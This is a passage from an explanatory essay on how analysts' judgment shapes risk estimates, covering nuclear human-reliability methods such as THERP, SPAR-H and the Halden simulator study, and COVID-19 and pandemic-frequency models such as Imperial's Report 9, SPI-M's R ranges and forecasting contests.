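Suppose inspectors find that one train in the two-train example would not have worked at any time in the past year. If failures are independent, the chance of core damage during that year was 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of failures are shared (β = 0.1), the chance that the second train would also have failed rises from 1 percent to about 11 percent, and the chance of core damage rises to about 1 in 900. Inspectors who establish why the first train failed may be able to replace the general β with evidence about that fault.

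Some regulatory uses depend on the total as well as the ranking. In a recent safety document for the United Kingdom, the reactor maker GE Vernova says it will assess a "Level 3" PSA against numerical targets for radiation dose and risk. A Level 3 PSA also covers the release of radioactivity after core damage and the harm to people, so it must give numerical answers to the kind of questions that divided the NUREG-1150 panels.

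## How human error probabilities are assigned and tested

Safety equipment often works only if operators start it, and they must first figure out what has gone wrong. Analysts therefore include operator failures in a plant's fault trees and event trees alongside failures of pumps and valves. Each operator failure needs a human error probability (HEP), the estimated chance that operators fail at a required task.

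These probabilities can account for much of a plant's estimated core damage frequency. When Kancev and Hausherr re-estimated them for 25 operator actions at the Gösgen plant in Switzerland using a different method, the estimated core damage frequency fell by about 33 percent (*HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation*, 2025). Lowering an error probability reduces only the frequency of accident sequences that include that error, so sequences with an error in at least one of the 25 actions must have made up at least about a third of the original total.

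Engineers can test a pump every month, but few crews ever face a serious accident. Analysts also can't simply pool the records of different events, because a crew's success with working gauges is little evidence of how it would cope with broken ones. Even practice is limited, and the crews in the Norwegian experiment described below trained for one of its two accidents only once every six years.

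### THERP and its handbook

Analysts assign human error probabilities using human reliability analysis (HRA). Kancev and Hausherr count at least a dozen established HRA methods. The most widely used is probably the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook.

An analyst using THERP divides a task into small steps and looks up a nominal error probability for each in the handbook. The analyst then multiplies each probability by factors for conditions such as stress and allows for the chance that someone will catch and correct the error. For diagnosis, the handbook has curves on which the probability of failure falls as the available time increases. On the most optimistic curve, the probability reaches 1 in 10,000 after 40 minutes, and the Gösgen analysts used no lower value.

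The analyst next adjusts for dependence between errors. An operator who has misunderstood the situation at one step is more likely to fail at the next, and a colleague who checks the work may share the misunderstanding. The analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence, each with its own formula for the chance of a second failure after a first. The table shows the results for a step with an error probability p of 0.01.

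| Dependence | Formula | Chance of a second failure |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.15 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.51 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

If p were 0.001 instead of 0.01, moderate dependence would still give 0.14. The choice of dependence level can therefore affect the result far more than the handbook value does. Analysts commonly choose the level based on whether the two tasks involve the same crew, procedure or location.

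The error probabilities in THERP, a method of human reliability analysis, come from judgment and sparse measurements, mostly made in the 1960s and outside the nuclear industry, according to an NRC review that Kancev and Hausherr cite.

### SPAR-H and its multipliers

SPAR-H, a simpler method from the Idaho National Laboratory, generalises THERP's approach. Its nominal error probability is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. "Diagnosis" covers all the thinking involved, even a simple decision to act. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) explain in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* that the action value is based on error rates for acts such as pressing a button or turning a dial.

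The analyst then rates eight performance-shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, and most of the multipliers derive from THERP. A multiplier of 1 leaves the nominal probability unchanged, and a larger one raises it.

Simple multiplication can give an impossible answer. Three factors of 5 would turn 0.01 into 1.25. When three or more factors are worse than nominal, the analyst therefore uses a corrected formula, where N is the nominal probability and F is the product of the multipliers:

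HEP = N × F / (N × (F − 1) + 1)

This is the same as multiplying the odds of failure by F instead of the probability, so the result always stays below one.

Consider a diagnosis under high stress (a multiplier of 2), in a highly complex situation (5), with poor procedures (5). F is 50, and the formula gives

0.01 × 50 / (0.01 × 49 + 1) = 0.5 / 1.49 ≈ 0.34

Another analyst might agree about the stress but call the situation moderately complex (2) and the procedures adequate (1). Only two factors are then worse than nominal, so no correction applies, and the result is 0.04. The table adds two more ways to rate the same task.

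| Analyst's view of the task | HEP |
|---|---|
| High stress, high complexity, poor procedures | 0.34 |
| High stress and poor procedures, which are what make the task complex | 0.10 |
| High stress, moderate complexity, adequate procedures | 0.04 |
| High stress, high complexity, poor procedures, but no diagnosis needed | 0.05 |

The second row follows a warning from Whaley and colleagues against counting one influence twice. They tell analysts to give two factors bad ratings only if each would hinder the crew by itself. The last row starts from the nominal probability for action, 0.001. When a task involves both thinking and acting, the analyst calculates a probability for each part and adds the two.

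The guidance narrows these choices but doesn't remove them. One rating for available time requires more than 30 minutes for diagnosis, so a small change in the estimated time can move a task to a different multiplier. Whaley and colleagues warn against relying on such precise estimates and say that analysts can't sharply separate some of the time ratings.

### Real crews in the Halden simulator

NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014, was the first major comparison of HRA predictions with the performance of real crews in accident scenarios. At Halden, Norway, fourteen licensed crews worked in a full simulator of a pressurised water reactor. Thirteen teams of analysts from industry, regulators and research institutes produced 14 sets of predictions. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who analysed their performance had not seen the predictions.

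Each crew faced two kinds of accident, each in a simple and a complicated version. In the first, a tube broke in a steam generator, where hot reactor water flows through thin tubes and boils separate water around them. The crew had to find the generator with the broken tube, isolate it, and cool and depressurise the reactor. In the complicated version, a steam pipe broke at the same time and the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak failed.

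In the second kind of accident, the steam generators lost their water supply. If a crew can't restore it, the procedures call for "bleed and feed", in which operators open relief valves on the reactor's cooling system and pump in fresh water. They should start when the level in two of the three generators falls below 12 percent. In the complicated version, two gauges stuck above 12 percent, so a crew that followed the instruction literally would never start bleed and feed.

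| Task | Conditions | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Shut off a leaking relief valve within five minutes | Indicator wrongly shows it closed | 7 of 7 |
| | Indicator shows it open | 0 of 7 |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators run dry | Two gauges stuck | 7 of 10 |
| | Gauges working | 0 of 10 |
| Find and isolate the broken generator in time | Broken steam pipe, no radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
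| | No complications | 1 of 14 |

The required action is the same in each pair of rows, but the failure rate changes greatly with the instruments and other conditions. An average error rate for shutting a valve would be badly wrong for both versions of the first task.

### What the analysts predicted

The teams' predictions for the same task differed widely, even though every team had the same detailed descriptions. After the NRC excluded the highest and lowest prediction for each task, the rest varied by a factor of up to about 100 in the tube-rupture scenarios and about 10 in the water-supply scenarios. No method's predictions were consistently high or low, so a regulator can't assume that a particular method errs on the safe side.

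Many teams underestimated how often crews would fail at the hardest tasks. One team estimated a 2.5 percent chance that a crew would fail to shut off the relief valve when the indicator wrongly showed it closed. All seven crews failed. If the estimate were correct and the crews were independent, the chance of that would be less than one in 100 billion. Another team estimated a 2 percent chance of failing to isolate the broken generator in the complicated version, and half the crews failed. Both teams had assumed that a crew following its emergency procedures no longer needed to diagnose anything, but crews in the simulator had to keep interpreting the plant's condition as they worked through the steps.

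The usual treatment of dependence led to errors in the opposite direction. The analysts also had to predict whether crews that missed the first deadline for starting bleed and feed would start it within 25 minutes after the generators ran dry. Many teams thought the first failure made a second more likely, and one put the probability of a second failure at 0.31. All seven crews that missed the first deadline met the second. By then the faulty gauges showed flat lines, which made the fault easier to recognise, and the crews had more time. Seven successes would still occur about 7 percent of the time if the 0.31 estimate were correct, so they don't disprove it, but they do support the NRC's criticism that the usual dependence rules neglect new information.

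The predictions had some value. Taken together, they put the four hardest tube-rupture tasks in the right order, and nearly all the teams gave the crews with stuck gauges more than a 10 percent chance of starting bleed and feed too late. The predictions for the five easier tube-rupture tasks were too similar to rank those tasks.

The ATHEANA and MERMOS methods rely more openly on expert judgment. Analysts describe how a crew could go wrong, looking for conditions that would make a mistake likely, and then estimate the probability. Analysts using methods of this kind often anticipated the difficulties that crews actually had, but this did not necessarily make their probabilities agree better with the results. NRC also could not easily trace how they had turned their descriptions into numbers.

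### Why so few failures limit the test

To compare the predictions with the results, the researchers used Bayes' rule to calculate a range for each task's true error probability. For the water-supply scenarios, they used the Jeffreys prior, the same kind of rule-based prior that Nic Lewis used for climate sensitivity. If k of n crews fail, the mean of the posterior is

(k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

None of the ten crews with working gauges failed, and for them this gives an error probability of about 0.05, which comes mostly from the prior. The 90 percent range runs from 0.0002 to 0.17, so two predictions that differ by a factor of 850 could both be consistent with the result. For the crews with stuck gauges, who failed in seven of ten attempts, the ends of the range differ by only about a factor of two.

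The experiment could therefore show that a prediction was far too low for a very hard task, but it could hardly test the small error probabilities that analysts assign to well-practised tasks. To show with 95 percent confidence that an error probability is below 0.001, researchers would need about 3,000 attempts without an error. With fourteen crews, each crew would have to repeat the scenario more than 200 times and would soon know what to expect.

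Deciding what counted as a failure also required judgment. Of the three crews that started bleed and feed in time despite the stuck gauges, two did so only because their own earlier actions had raised the reactor's pressure, which is another signal to start. The third recognised that the gauges were faulty, but the expert observers rated it low for waiting too long. Crews that missed a deadline often completed the task later, and every crew eventually isolated the broken steam generator.

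Because the counts were uninformative for the easier tasks, the researchers also ranked all the tasks by difficulty, using near misses and the problems they had watched crews overcome. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, a paper on the Halden study and its American successor, calls this ranking partly subjective. For example, one crew in 14 failed to depressurise the reactor properly in the simple version and one in 14 failed to isolate the generator in time, but the researchers ranked depressurisation as harder. The ranking was a sensible use of the evidence, but it meant that expert judgment also shaped part of the standard they used to test the experts.

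A plant's analysts also can't copy the observed failure rates directly into a safety assessment, because the crews lacked one of their usual members and used screens instead of the conventional controls at their home plant. Many of the scenarios were also harder than those in a standard assessment, and the deadlines were often stricter.

### Different analysts using the same method

Two of the Halden teams used SPAR-H, which Boring and Blackman describe as reliable and easy to use. One team came from the NRC and the other from the Idaho National Laboratory. The Idaho team consisted of Harold Blackman and April Whaley, who have both written about how the method works.

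The NRC team classed most tasks as action only, which starts from 0.001, because the crews were following procedures. In the water-supply scenarios, the Idaho team included diagnosis, which starts from 0.01, in every task. The NRC team treated the misleading gauges as part of the situation's complexity, for which the largest multiplier is 5, while the Idaho team treated them as an ergonomic problem, for which it is 50. An analyst who made both of the NRC team's choices could assign a task 0.001 × 5, or 0.005, while one who made both of the Idaho team's choices would assign the same task 0.01 × 50, or 0.5.

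The NRC team justified its choices by quoting the manual, and the error probabilities it predicted for the hardest tasks were too low. The Idaho team did not underestimate these probabilities, but analysts without that team's experience would have had only the manual to rely on. The Idaho team's better results are therefore weak evidence that the method works well in ordinary use. In their guidance, Whaley and colleagues now tell analysts to include both diagnosis and action unless they can justify leaving one out.

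The Halden study mostly had one team per method, so the researchers could not separate the effects of the methods from those of the people using them. A follow-up study on an American plant's simulator assigned two or three teams to each of four methods, nine teams in all. In one scenario, the four participating crews lost the cooling water while an unrelated electrical fault kept them busy with alarms, and all four failed to protect the seals of the reactor's coolant pumps in time. Three of the four failed to contain a tube rupture that followed a loss of the water supply. All three crews that faced a tube rupture without complications contained it.

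Every team correctly identified the uncomplicated tube rupture as the easiest task, but their probabilities for it differed by a factor of about 1,000, far more than for any other task. Some of the disagreement came from analysts applying the same method differently. Of the three teams using one method, two ignored the chance that a crew would correct its own mistake and one included it. SPAR-H results seemed to vary more between teams than those of the other methods, but two or three teams per method are too few to measure the difference reliably.

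Agreement between the teams was not a sign of accuracy either. Their predictions agreed best on a task that no crew performed, where eight of the nine were within a factor of ten of one another and two were identical. Nobody could check these predictions, because the task would have arisen only if a crew had let the reactor shut down automatically, and every crew shut it down by hand first.

Some totals also looked reasonable even though the reasoning behind them was wrong. For one challenging task, a team attributed most of its estimated error probability to carrying out the action, although the difficulty lay in diagnosis. A plant that relied on this analysis might improve its controls instead of giving its crews the clearer information they needed.

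### Two methods at the Gösgen plant

These disagreements matter for a plant's overall risk only if the tasks appear in important accident sequences. Kancev and Hausherr measured the effect on overall risk directly at Gösgen. They kept THERP for errors in carrying out the 25 actions but replaced its diagnosis curves with another method, HCR/ORE, which estimates the chance that a crew responds too late.

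Its users assume that the logarithms of crews' response times follow a bell curve. If T is the time available, M the median response time and σ the spread, the probability of a late response is

P = 1 − Φ(ln(T/M) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The analyst starts with a nominal M and adjusts it for the crew's experience, its stress and the quality of its controls and displays. For one Gösgen action, the nominal time was 60 minutes. The adjustments for stress and for controls below the "good" standard raised it to 60 × 1.28 × 1.44, or about 111 minutes. If the analysts had rated the controls "good", M would have been 77 minutes.

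To see how much that rating could matter, suppose the crew has 150 minutes and σ is 0.5. The probability of a late response is then 27 percent if the median response time is 111 minutes and 9 percent if it is 77 minutes.

Changing the method lowered 12 of the Gösgen probabilities, raised 11 and left two the same to the precision reported. The mean HEP for one action fell from 0.014 to 0.0034, while for another it rose from 0.0045 to 0.053. The largest increases were proportionally greater than the largest reductions, but the core damage frequency fell by a third, so the actions whose probabilities fell must have mattered more in the plant's accident sequences.

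Nothing at the plant had changed. The drop is larger than the 10 to 25 percent that the NRC found at four American plants when it ignored common-cause failures, although comparisons between plants are rough. The drop is much smaller than the differences between some individual predictions at Halden, partly because some accident sequences don't depend on these actions.

The comparison can't show which result is closer to the truth. Both methods estimate the chance of a correct diagnosis largely from the time available, and HCR/ORE's users in effect assume that a crew will always reach the right diagnosis given enough time. Neither method explains why a crew might be misled, as the crews with stuck gauges at Halden were. HCR/ORE also leaves out the possibility that a crew takes a wrong action and makes matters worse.

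### Replacing judgment with simulator data

HCR/ORE can reduce reliance on judgment because a plant can time its own crews in a simulator. If the plant lacks suitable measurements, analysts may use operators' estimates or data from earlier experiments. The nominal times in the Gösgen comparison are all round numbers, such as 2, 5 and 60 minutes, which look more like estimates than measurements. The data behind the method's assumed bell curve are not public, so outsiders can't check how well the curve fits them.

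The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute have also been developing a method called IDHEAS, which uses decision trees to reduce the differences between analysts. It follows the Halden study's recommendation to combine detailed accounts of how crews fail with a more structured way of turning them into probabilities. A common structure should make analysts' estimates more consistent, but they could still all be too high or too low.

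Simulator data are most informative when they show which conditions cause crews to fail. In the relief-valve test, every crew failed when the indicator was wrong and none failed when it was right. If equipment records showed that such an indicator gives a false reading once in 1,000 times, false readings would contribute about 0.001 to the overall chance that a crew fails to shut the valve. An analyst could base that estimate on the simulator results and equipment records, without asking an expert to guess the overall probability. However, someone still has to think of the other conditions that might mislead a crew.

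## Where judgment enters epidemic models

Epidemiologists can check their predictions more often than reactor analysts, who rarely have a real accident to compare with a predicted one. New outbreaks occur every year, and epidemiologists can check a forecast of next week's cases within days. But some of their best-known figures describe what an epidemic would do over many months if nobody responded, and these are much harder to check.

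### Compartments and the reproduction number

A compartment model sorts a population into groups and calculates how people move between them. The simplest has three groups: susceptible, infected and recovered. If S people out of N are susceptible and I are infected, then

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

The transmission rate β is how quickly an infected person infects others. The recovery rate is γ, so the average infectious period is 1/γ. People who recover are immune.

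At first almost everyone is susceptible, and infections grow at the rate β − γ. The basic reproduction number, R0, is β/γ, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. As immunity builds up, the effective reproduction number, R, falls to R0 × S/N. The epidemic shrinks once R drops below 1, but the remaining cases still infect others on the way down. The share of the population infected by the end, z, is the solution of

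z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z)

Suppose an outbreak starts with one case. The table shows how many cases there are in the tenth generation of infections and how many people eventually catch the disease.

| R0 | Cases in the tenth generation | Share infected by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 2.4 | 6,300 | 88% |
| 2.6 | 14,100 | 90% |

Raising R0 by 30 percent, from 2.0 to 2.6, makes the tenth generation of infections 14 times as large but adds only about 14 percent to the final number infected. An error in R0 therefore affects a forecast of when hospitals will fill up much more than it affects an estimate of the final number infected.

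Epidemiologists estimate deaths by multiplying the number of infections by the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die. Researchers have to estimate the rate's denominator because it includes infected people who never took a test.

*Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* (Pellis, Birrell and colleagues, 2022) points out that the final share of people infected depends on R0 alone only in the simplest models. In models that separate people by age or place, the share also depends on who meets whom.

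### The 510,000 deaths in Report 9

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020), its ninth report on COVID-19, usually called Report 9. The team had adapted a simulation built for influenza pandemics. The simulation uses census and commuting data to place individual people in households, schools and workplaces, and models the spread of infection through their contacts.

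If nobody took precautions, they expected 81 percent of people in Great Britain to catch the virus and about 510,000 to die, not counting extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals. The simple three-group model gives 88 percent for the same R0, so the choice of model changes the estimate by seven percentage points. The table shows where some of the inputs came from.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
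| R0 | 2.4 (also tried 2.0 to 2.6) | Early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan |
| Infection fatality rate | 0.9% (range 0.4–1.4%) | Cases from China, adjusted for age |
| Infectiousness of people with symptoms | 50% higher than without | Assumption |
| Contacts in schools | Twice those elsewhere | Assumption, to match infections among children in past influenza pandemics |
| Hospital patients who need critical care | 30% | Early reports from three countries, passed on by a professor |
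| Critical-care patients who die | 50% | Expert clinical opinion |
| Households that comply with quarantine | 50% | Assumption |

Some of the inputs most openly based on judgment hardly affect the estimate of 510,000 deaths. Ferguson and colleagues set the death rate outside critical care so that total deaths matched the infection fatality rate. If the clinicians were wrong that 50 percent of critical care patients would die, the simulation misjudged how many deaths occurred in critical care, but the total stayed the same. Assumptions about compliance with quarantine affect only the scenarios that include quarantine.

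The infection fatality rate affects the estimate most, because deaths are proportional to it. Using the ends of its range changes the estimate from 510,000 deaths to about 230,000 or 790,000. In the simple model, changing R0 to 2.0 or 2.6 changes the total by less than 10 percent. The estimate therefore depends mainly on a rate derived from data, although the data were at most a few months old and came from another country.

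The policy conclusion was less sensitive to the model's assumptions than the estimated death toll was. The best package of measures short of suppressing the epidemic would halve deaths and cut peak demand for critical care by two-thirds, but demand would still be eight times the available capacity. The conclusion that these measures were not enough would be reversed only if the estimate of demand were eight times too high. Ferguson and colleagues also found that the relative effectiveness of different policies hardly changed when they varied R0 and the infection fatality rate. Reactor analysts likewise trust their ranking of accident sequences more than their estimate of total risk.

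### What happened when researchers varied the inputs

The Imperial code, CovidSim, has 940 input parameters. Computational scientists in Amsterdam, London and Poznań later tested how errors in these parameters would affect the code's results. With advice from the Imperial team, they picked out 60 parameters that might matter and narrowed these down to 19. They gave each of the 19 a uniform distribution and ran the code 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. In both, the government closes schools and imposes social distancing when critical-care admissions pass a threshold, and lifts these measures when admissions fall.

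Three parameters accounted for about half the variance in predicted deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other. They were the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious), the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before people with symptoms isolate. The latent period mattered most only in the early weeks. The other two describe behavior that nobody could measure before the policies began.

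To compare the spread of the inputs and the results, the scientists divided each standard deviation by its mean. This ratio averaged about 0.20 for the inputs. For the predicted deaths it was 0.61 in the stricter scenario and 0.39 in the looser one, so the code magnified the uncertainty two to three times. Report 9 had given a single figure of 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The average across the new runs was almost double that, and the upper tail reached five or six times the original figure.

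The scientists also relied on judgment in designing this test. They let one household contact rate vary by 20 percent in each direction, and acknowledged that they could just as well have chosen 15 percent. They kept R0 and the policy thresholds fixed within each scenario.

Even the wider ranges did not match Britain's recorded deaths, partly because the simulated epidemic started too late. Varying the parameters could not correct a wrong scenario or a missing process. Adding processes does not always help. Wood and Wit (2021) warn in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* that extra detail may make a model more realistic but also adds assumptions, which become harder to check as they interact. They re-examined another model of the English epidemic, whose simplest version tracks 684 quantities in each region.

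### Why nobody could check the no-response scenario

By the end of 2020 the United Kingdom had recorded 75,346 deaths within 28 days of a positive test, about 15 percent of the 510,000 projected. The projection was for an epidemic in which nobody changed their behaviour, which Ferguson and colleagues had called unlikely, and by then the country had been through two national lockdowns. The lower count therefore doesn't show that the projection was too high. Estimating how many people would have died otherwise requires another model, with its own assumptions about what people would have done.

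Some of the inputs can be checked against later estimates. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports that in October 2020 the Imperial team estimated the United Kingdom's infection fatality rate at 1.18 percent. That is inside the March range but above its central value, and would by itself raise the projected 510,000 deaths to about 670,000. The later estimate is useful evidence that the March figure was not wildly inflated, though it comes from the same team. But no later data could show how many people would have carried on as normal while deaths rose into the hundreds of thousands.

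### How SPI-M agreed on a range for R

Each week the British government published a range for the effective reproduction number, relying on SPI-M, its scientific advisers' modelling group, and from 2021 also on modellers at the UK Health Security Agency.

Nobody can observe R directly. Researchers can estimate the growth rate of infections, r, from surveillance data, but need a further assumption to convert it. In the three-group model r is β − γ and R is β/γ, so

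R = 1 + r/γ

If infections grow by about 5 percent a day, R is 1.25 with an infectious period of five days and 1.4 with eight. If infections are steady, R is 1 with either period. In this model, the assumed infectious period affects how far R is from 1 but not whether the epidemic is growing.

The choice of data can affect estimates of the effective reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. In one example from 2021, models fitted to reported cases gave a combined range for R of 0.98 to 1.15, while models fitted to hospital data gave 0.80 to 0.93 (Manley, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R*). Over five generations, infections would grow by more than a third at the midpoint of the first range and fall by about half at the midpoint of the second. Case counts change with the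 number and kind of people who get tested. Hospital admissions lag further behind infections and are a weaker guide to infections among young people, who seldom need hospital care.

The group combined the models with a random-effects calculation, which treats each model's estimate as a common average plus that model's own deviation and error. When the models disagree more, the estimated deviations are larger and the combined range is wider. Multiplying likelihoods, as climate scientists did for climate sensitivity, lacks this safeguard.

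But the result is a range for the average of the models, so it narrows as models are added. If the estimates scatter around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.11, the 90 percent range for the average is 0.91 to 1.09 with four models and 0.95 to 1.05 with 13. As with climate models, adding more models doesn't remove an error they share. The published range was wider because the group rounded it outwards to one decimal place, which gives 0.9 to 1.1 in both cases.

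Members used judgment at several stages. Each team had chosen its own data and assumptions. The group weighted all the models equally because it had no true value of R to score them against. At a weekly meeting, the modellers discussed the results and could leave out a model if it had a clear error or behaved in a way they couldn't justify epidemiologically. A review group of government modellers, officials and academics then approved the final figures.

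Manley and colleagues recalculated the range for two dates in 2021 with weights that balanced the types of data or the types of model. They got very similar results, so equal weighting made little difference on those dates. They could not test the effect of the discussions this way. Pellis and colleagues, several of whom supplied models, write that the group treated model outputs as independent expert "opinions", partly because the teams had limited contact with one another. But many of the models used the same case counts or hospital records, so their errors were not fully independent.

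New methods were also hard to test because there was no true value to compare them with. *Fitting the reproduction number from UK coronavirus case data* compares its estimates with the SPI-M range under the heading "Validation by appeal to authority" and acknowledges that simple and detailed models might be wrong in the same way.

A single model's estimate could still have a large effect. In June 2020, one model put R in North West England at 1.01, with a 51 percent probability that it was above 1. Pellis and colleagues report that this estimate was the justification for keeping schools closed in Greater Manchester while others were reopening. The estimated chance that the epidemic was growing was almost exactly even, and officials had to decide how to respond.

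### Forecasting contests between people and models

Short-term forecasts are easier to test because the outcome is soon known. From 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub and similar projects in Europe collected weekly forecasts from many teams and combined them into ensembles. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* compared forecasts from 13 teams over ten weeks. The ensemble did well, especially in how often its ranges contained the outcome, but was not clearly better than the individual models. The study focused on forecasts one and two weeks ahead because policy changes affect longer ones more.

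Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, asked what modelling adds to a researcher's own judgment. Over 21 weeks, they collected forecasts from 32 volunteers, about half of them self-described experts, who saw recent data and drew predictions on a website. A typical forecast combined the answers of only six people. The researchers also submitted two models of their own, which they deliberately left unadjusted.

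Each forecast's score is the width of its ranges plus a penalty for outcomes that fell outside them, so lower scores are better. The table compares scores for forecasts two weeks ahead with those of the ensemble of other teams' models, which had about five members on average.

| Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of other models | 1 | 1 |
| Volunteers | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Model that extends the current R | 1.40 | 1.79 |
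| Model that derives deaths from earlier cases | – | 1.22 |

In November 2020, cases in Germany stopped rising after the government announced a partial lockdown. No method predicted this, but the volunteers adapted fastest, possibly because they had read the news. The model that extended the current trend predicted far too many cases. Deaths follow cases after a delay that a model can calculate, and the ensemble predicted deaths more accurately than the volunteers did.

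The volunteers were also overconfident. Their 90 percent ranges for cases contained the outcome 55 percent of the time two weeks ahead and 38 percent of the time four weeks ahead. The models' ranges for cases were too narrow as well, especially for forecasts further ahead. For deaths, the ensemble's 90 percent ranges contained the outcome more than 90 percent of the time, even four weeks ahead.

With so few volunteers, the result may not hold elsewhere. In a British follow-up, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, the human ensemble performed about as well as the European hub's ensemble for both cases and deaths, but the comparison depended on how the researchers scored the forecasts. Some participants predicted R, and a simulation converted their predictions into cases and deaths. This method performed as well as direct forecasting for cases but worse for deaths.

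Results were similar for Ebola, in a setting where local knowledge should have helped. For *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists during the last months of the 2018–2020 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and asked them to estimate how many cases each health zone would have the following month. The specialists' combined forecasts scored about the same as those of two simple models, but the models tended to be better at ranking the zones by risk. For January 2020, the specialists gave no chance of 20 or more cases in Beni, which then reported 22.

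Individuals' longer-range forecasts were worse. In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts, mostly statisticians and mathematical modellers, and 2,086 laypeople to predict the pandemic's toll by the end of the year. The median expert expected 30,000 deaths in the United Kingdom and the median layperson expected 20,000. The recorded number was 75,346. Participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the answer. The table shows how often these ranges did.

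| Question | Experts | Laypeople with high numeracy scores | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 36% | 16% | 10% |
| UK infections | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| Fatality rate worldwide | 42% | 10% | 10% |
| Fatality rate in the UK | 57% | 27% | 20% |

Experts were clearly better than laypeople, even numerate ones, but the experts' ranges were still much too narrow. Only the first answer, the number of deaths, is a count. Recchia and colleagues based the other three on Imperial's October estimates of the infection fatality rate. They divided UK deaths by 1.18 percent to get 6.4 million infections. The March value of 0.9 percent would have given 8.4 million. The choice of rate doesn't affect the experts' poor result on deaths.

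### The yearly chance of a severe pandemic

To estimate how often severe pandemics occur, researchers have to decide which past epidemics to count and how to extend the record to events larger than any in it. A forecast for next month, by contrast, can start from this week's cases.

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled a record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with death tolls for 182 of them. They left out continuing epidemics such as HIV and those that vaccines or treatments had ended. They also excluded all epidemics after 1945 because it was hard to tell how these had ended. They measured intensity as deaths per year divided by world population, which gave 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year for the 1918 influenza.

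For severe epidemics, they found that the probability of exceeding an intensity i falls slowly, in proportion to i^(−0.71). The estimated frequency of the most extreme epidemics depends heavily on this exponent. If an epidemic of some intensity or worse happens once in 50 years, more intense ones would happen at the rates in the table, which covers this exponent and two others.

| Exponent | Ten times as intense | A hundred times as intense |
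|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | Once in 260 years | Once in 1,300 years |
| 1 | Once in 500 years | Once in 5,000 years |
| 1.5 | Once in 1,600 years | Once in 50,000 years |

An exponent below 1 also makes the average intensity infinite unless the analyst sets a maximum. The average then depends on that maximum, just as some estimates of climate sensitivity depended on where the analyst capped the prior.

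Marani and colleagues had to choose the intensity above which to fit the curve, and they describe this as a deliberate choice for which there is no accepted method. The fitted curve stayed nearly the same across a 40-fold range of thresholds and when they randomly changed every recorded intensity by up to 50 percent, which is good support for the curve within the range of the data. In a conference abstract, they extended the curve to a pandemic that kills most of humanity, and estimated that one would occur on average within 12,000 years. A pandemic that killed half the world's population in a year would be almost 90 times as intense as that of 1918, the most intense on record, so the 12,000-year estimate depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve.

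The yearly chance also depends on how often new epidemics start, which varied ninefold over the record. Marani and colleagues kept the intensity curve from before 1945 and combined it with the rate of new epidemics in different periods.

| Event | Assumption | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| As intense as 1918 | Rate of new epidemics around 1918 | 91 years |
| | Constant rate, standard statistical model | 235 years |
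| | Rate in 2000–2019 | 400 years |
| | Three times the 2000–2019 rate | 127 years |
| As intense as COVID-19 | Recorded deaths | 59 years |
| | Eight times the recorded deaths | 209 years |

The last row is meant to make COVID-19 comparable with older epidemics, which spread with fewer controls. The factor of eight came from a modelling study of what would have happened in some countries without restrictions, so the estimated frequency of pandemics depends on a number that nobody can check. So does the 38 percent chance, highlighted by Marani and colleagues, of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a lifetime of 100 years. The same calculation gives 82 percent when it uses recorded deaths.

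In a later paper, *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues estimate the yearly chance of a pandemic with COVID-19's death toll at 2 to 3 percent, or once in 33 to 50 years. They think the historical record is too sparse, too incomplete and too affected by changing conditions to use directly, so they simulated a large catalogue of possible epidemics. The simulations account for how viruses jump from animals to people, how travellers spread them and how well governments respond.

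Marani's figures correspond to 1.7 percent a year with recorded deaths and 0.5 percent with the factor of eight. The 1.7 percent figure is close to the later estimate, although one team measured deaths per year and the other total deaths. The agreement is encouraging because the methods are so different, but it concerns an event that has just happened and provides little evidence about pandemics far worse than COVID-19.

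Madhav and colleagues modelled only respiratory viruses and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. They left out laboratory accidents, deliberate releases and diseases still unknown to science, and therefore call their result a lower bound. Outsiders can't easily find out how much the result depends on their other choices, because some of the data and the model code are proprietary, according to the 2023 working-paper version.

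## Testing models of catastrophes that have never been observed

No pandemic has killed half the world's population, so researchers have no past cases against which to check a model's estimate of how often one would. They can still test parts of the model, or compare its results with smaller disasters and near misses. How much these indirect tests prove depends on how closely the rare event resembles the common ones.

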